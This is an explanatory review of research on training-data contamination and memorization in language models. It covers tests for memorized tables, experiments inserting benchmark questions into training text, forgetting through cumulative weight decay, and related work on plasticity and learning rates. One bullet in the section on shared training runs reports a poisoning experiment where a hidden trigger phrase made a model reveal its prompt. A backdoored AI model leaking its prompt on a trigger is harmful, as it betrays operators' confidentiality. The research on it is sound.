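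A replication with two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, complicates the explanation. Their accuracy on the popular datasets declined similarly across the formats, but Iris was the only dataset that the tests suggested they had memorized in full. A model may benefit from having seen a table even if it cannot recite it, or part of the decline may have a cause other than memorization.

### Tests on newer models

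GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, but other researchers have applied the tests to newer models. Bordt and his collaborators released the tests as a software package called tabmemcheck. According to PyPI's *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Data*, the package works through prompts alone, so it can also test models whose inner workings are secret.

Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen (2025), in *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data*, tried similar tests on 15 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. They found more contamination in larger, less open models, and usually more in newer versions. They could run only small open models, so their comparison can't separate the effects of size and openness. In one new test, a model has to tell real rows from rows with one altered value. Gemini 1.5 was right 70% of the time, compared with the 50%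 expected from guessing.

Some users of the package have drawn stronger conclusions than it supports. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) treats GPT-4o's correct column names and realistic rows for a heart disease dataset as a sign of memorization. Under the workshop paper's definitions, the correct column names show only knowledge of the dataset, and the realistic rows could come from learning rather than memorization.

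The main criticism is that the tests miss too much. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, ran all four tests on open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and found no memorization of the Adult dataset. On Iris, the models completed between 1 and 182 of 250 rows. They consider it implausible that the models had not encountered a dataset as famous as Adult, and propose multiple-choice questions instead, such as picking the real row out of five. With these they found contamination in four of eight datasets. But they count a model as contaminated if it beats random guessing, and a model might do that just by having learned which ages and marital statuses tend to go together. They accept that this is weak evidence unless the model also beats guesses based on how common each value is.

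*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) proposes another test that does not require exact recall. The prompt includes examples of every answer except one, and the model then has to classify only cases with the missing answer. A method that relies only on the examples would get all of these wrong, and eight conventional methods scored zero. A language model that gets some right must be using prior knowledge, which could be memory of the dataset or general knowledge about flowers or diseases.

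## How language models forget their training data, 2024 to 2026

Bordt did not know what OpenAI had put into GPT-4's training data, so he had to infer from the model's answers which tables it had memorized. He then turned to models he could train himself. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (ICML 2025), Bordt, Suraj Srinivas, Valentyn Boreiko and von Luxburg deliberately added test questions to the training text and measured how much this raised the models' test scores.

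### Adding test questions to the training text

The researchers trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch, inserting benchmark questions with the correct answers at random places in the training text. They inserted some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times. The questions came from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, and MMLU, which covers school and university subjects. They kept another 10,000 questions out of the text and measured the effect of contamination as the difference in accuracy between the inserted and held-out questions.

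This comparison works only if seeing one question does not help a model answer another. All the benchmarks contained near-duplicates, so the researchers removed thousands of questions. As a check, they gave the held-out questions to a heavily contaminated model and a clean one. The contaminated model got 42.2% right and the clean one 41.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

The effect also depends on the amount of training text. A well-known rule from the developers of the Chinchilla model is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Bordt and colleagues measure training text in multiples of this amount, so 1x Chinchilla is about 2.5 billion tokens for their smallest model. Many recent models are trained on 10x or more.

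In models trained on 7 billion tokens, four repeats raised accuracy by 5 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. The models differed in training as well as size, since 7 billion tokens is almost 3 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for the smallest but only about 0.2 times that amount for the largest. When the researchers kept the size at 124 million parameters and added more text, the effect shrank. Twelve repeats raised accuracy by 18 points at 2 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount and had no measurable effect at 15 times.

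If the amount of text grows in step with the model, contamination remains a serious problem. These are the accuracies at 1x Chinchilla:

| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 repeats | 12 repeats | 144 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

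The researchers estimate from the third row that a single copy could add as much as 3 points, although one copy of 10,000 questions makes up only about 0.003% of that model's training text.

### What happens after the last repeat

To measure forgetting, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the questions between 1x and 2x Chinchilla and then continued training on other text. After a further 1x Chinchilla of training, every level of contamination still raised the score. After a further 5x, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on the held-out ones. When the researchers instead kept training on the same 100 million tokens, the effect of contamination levelled off above zero, so full forgetting required new text.

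The result for 144 repeats applies only when the repeats stop early. Developers often shuffle their training text, so leaked questions could keep appearing until the end of training. In a later experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk spread the repeats over a whole training run at 7x Chinchilla. Four repeats added only about one point, but 144 still added 19 points.

The 2025 paper also tests OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers took a partly trained version, inserted four benchmarks four times each and continued training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, and 87% of this gain disappeared over the next 25,000 steps, which was 13% of the remaining training. By then, scores on two of the benchmarks were no longer measurably inflated, while scores on the other two were still inflated by about 2 points. A 1-billion-parameter version followed almost the same curve but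 needed only about a sixth as many tokens, in line with its smaller size.

### Cumulative weight decay

One cause of forgetting is weight decay, the setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. With AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, each step shrinks the old weights and then adds an update based on the current text:

$$\theta_t = (1-\gamma_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \gamma_t\,\hat{g}_t$$

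Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\gamma_t$ for the learning rate (which controls the size of the step), $\lambda$ for the weight decay and $\hat{g}_t$ for the direction of the update. Every later step also shrinks what this step added. The share of an update from step $s$ that is left at a later step $t$ is therefore a product, which Bordt and colleagues call the cumulative weight decay:

$$w(s,t) = (1-\lambda\gamma_{s+1})\,(1-\lambda\gamma_{s+2})\cdots(1-\lambda\gamma_{t})$$

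Because $\ln(1-x) \le -x$, after $T$ steps with an average learning rate of $\gamma_{\text{avg}}$ this product is at most $e^{-\lambda\gamma_{\text{avg}}T}$. With a weight decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, each step removes 0.003% of what is left. The share falls below 1% after

$$T = \frac{\ln 100}{0.1 \times 0.0003} \approx 153{,}500 \text{ steps}$$

With a weight decay of 0.3, this would take about 51,200 steps.

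The product measures only an update's direct contribution to the weights. An early update also affects all later ones, which are computed from weights it has already changed. To test whether the product is still informative about forgetting, the researchers continued training the contaminated 124-million-parameter model with four different weight decay settings. The model forgot faster at higher settings, and in all four cases it forgot faster than one would expect from the product. It also forgot with no weight decay, so forgetting must have other causes too.

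Anyone who knows a model's learning rates and weight decay can compute the product without training anything. By the end of training, the updates from the first 40% of training for OLMo-7B, and the first 10% for Meta's Llama 3 405B, shrink to almost nothing. The researchers conclude that both models have likely forgotten the data from those stages, but they call this analysis heuristic. They had to assume a weight decay of 0.1 for Llama and did not measure what it had forgotten. Experiments on a model about 3,000 times smaller than Llama suggested that models forget at least as fast as the product shrinks.

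Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) provide some independent support in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They tested finished models with up to 3.9 billion parameters on the models' own training text to see which parts they predicted best. A closely related formula predicted the pattern well, but only with a correction, because the models forgot early text faster than the formula alone implied.

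Their formula also includes the learning rate when the model trains on the text. Text from the end of training can therefore have little effect on the model if the learning rate is already close to zero. Bergsma and colleagues use this to explain why practice problems at the end of training did not improve Llama 3 405B's score on a math benchmark. They estimate that this phase lasted only about three training steps.

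### A reply and tests on larger models

Earlier experiments had shown that contamination raises scores, which seemed to contradict the finding that it can have no effect. *The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, explains both results by a model's capacity and its incentive to memorize. Capacity is the number of parameters, and the incentive is how much the model can reduce its training loss (its average prediction error) by memorizing the test questions. The incentive is smaller when the questions make up a smaller share of the training text. This explanation fits the experiments in which Bordt and colleagues spread the questions over the whole run, but it does not account for effects of timing, because a question's share of the text is the same whenever the model sees it.

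In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested both the share and the timing. They inserted benchmark questions, book passages and biographies up to 256 times into the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model memorized less of nearly every kind of text when it trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. To test timing, they put all the inserted text in one part of the training run for several 1-billion-parameter models. A model trained on it only in the first quarter had not memorized it by the end, while one trained on it only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model trained on it throughout. Forgetting explains this difference, which the reply's two factors are not enough to explain because the share was the same each time.

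The second timing result conflicts with the 2025 contamination paper, where evenly spread questions had a larger effect than those concentrated near the end. I give more weight to the Hubble result on this point because Wei and colleagues trained separate models for each period, while Bordt and colleagues relied on chance differences in where the questions appeared.

Training on more text does not remove the effect of heavy contamination. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) includes a new analysis of the Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens. The larger model, trained on about 3.7 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, still had strongly inflated scores when the contaminated text was repeated a moderate or high number of times. The smaller model, trained on about 22 times the optimal amount, showed large effects only at high numbers of repeats. Both models are far smaller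 than Llama 3 405B, so these results cannot confirm the estimate for that model.

These benchmarks mostly ask a model to choose between given answers. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used competition math problems, which require a model to write out a solution. Their models, with up to 344 million parameters, gained little from ten or fewer copies of the test in their training data but did extremely well with about 100. Training on fresh text again weakened the effect. The researchers trained a separate model for each number of copies, and describe Bordt's method of testing several numbers in one run as "cheaper but messier".

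Bordt and colleagues tested only exact copies. They cited earlier work in which a model with 13 billion parameters gained over 20 points from reworded questions, but expected their own models to be too small to show this properly. In the 2026 math experiment, small models lost their entire advantage when the researchers reworded the problems, which supports that expectation. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) treats such rewordings as a separate kind of contamination, which a search for exact copies would miss.

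Bordt and colleagues also warn against applying their results to private data, since models may forget random strings or unique personal details differently. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) supports this caution by showing that some emails a model had apparently forgotten could be extracted again after it trained on text that partly overlapped with them. In slides for a talk at the Tübingen AI Center, Bordt listed as an open question whether "latent knowledge" of forgotten examples remains in a model.

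### Ten experiments in one training run

*Train Once, Answer All*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, grew out of Bordt's interest in research that universities can afford. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. They ran ten experiments at once, which together changed 1.8% of the training text. They kept the original model's starting weights and the order of the remaining text so that they could compare the two models directly. The run took 15 days on one machine with eight GPUs.

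Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies by other groups or by Bordt himself, and all five reached the same main conclusions:

- **Contamination:** more repeats raised scores more, and the model forgot much of the effect.
- **Planted secrets:** the model leaked secrets made of rare tokens most easily.
- **Poisoning:** a hidden trigger phrase made the model reveal its prompt.
- **Verbatim completion:** the model completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word, although it had never seen them in exactly that form.
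- **Forgetting curves:** the model predicted a batch of text much better right after training on it, then lost much of this advantage.

The verbatim result also matters for the tests on tables, because reproducing a passage does not always prove that the exact passage was in the training data.

In one of the new experiments, the researchers added facts about invented people and things to the training text. Every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm checked how well the model had learned the facts and adjusted how often they appeared. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly. In another experiment, 0.09% of the training text consisted of artificial math problems, and the model learned to solve some that needed more steps to solve than any it had seen.

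Sharing a run is only valid if the experiments do not affect one another. Formally, the outcome $Y_i$ of experiment $i$ should have the same distribution whichever set $T$ of other experiments is in the run:

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

Checking this directly for ten experiments could take up to 1,024 training runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead continued training a partly trained model for a few steps, with about 1% of the text coming from one experiment, and then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment and for all of them together.

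The test can detect interference. On benchmarks, it showed that training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science benchmark, raised accuracy on its harder counterpart, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points. It detected no significant interference among the experiments, although it was not suitable for the one on verbatim completion. It also can't detect effects that build up over a whole run, because it uses only a few steps of training.

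The successful replications and a check by Wei and colleagues are further evidence that the approach works. Wei and colleagues trained three models, each with one kind of inserted text, and the results matched those of a model trained with all three kinds. The experiments also had little effect on the model's general ability, as it answered 55.2% of 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for the original. Bordt and Pawelczyk still advise against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or change a large part of the text.

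### Weight decay and later training

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, Han and colleagues study how weight decay affects plasticity, a pretrained model's ability to learn new tasks when developers train it further. They pretrained models with different weight decay settings and then fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a specific task. The twelve tasks included step-by-step reasoning, common sense and giving less harmful answers. The last column of the table gives the best setting for the average result on the six reasoning tasks:

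| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best setting for pretraining loss | Best setting after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row shows the clearest conflict. The usual setting of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.609 on unseen text, against 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0. After fine-tuning, both higher settings gave better results than 0.1, and 0.3 was best, so a developer who chose the model with the lowest pretraining loss would have missed the better one. For the 4-billion-parameter model, however, one setting was best both before and after fine-tuning. The table shows only the best of the values the researchers tried, so the true optima may lie somewhat higher or lower.

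Han and colleagues offer three possible explanations. With more weight decay, simple classifiers could more easily identify the topic or mood of a text from the model's internal activations. The matrices that control which earlier tokens the model attends to had a simpler structure. The gap between the model's loss on training text and on new text was smaller, which suggests that the model retained fewer details of individual examples. The researchers did not establish which of these changes, if any, caused the better results. They caution that for very large models with long training runs, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than plasticity.

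Bordt also worked on the learning rate, the other setting in the cumulative weight decay. In the NeurIPS paper *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) ask why large networks can learn with higher learning rates than theory allows. In theory, the learning rate for a network with layers of width $n$ must shrink like $1/n$ to keep training stable, but in practice the best rates often shrink only about as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They prove that the loss function explains the difference. Language models usually train with cross-entropy loss, which first converts the raw outputs into probabilities. As the network gets wider, the raw outputs can grow without limit while the loss and the updates stay stable, and the inner layers can keep learning. With squared error, which uses the raw outputs directly, the same growth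 makes training break down.
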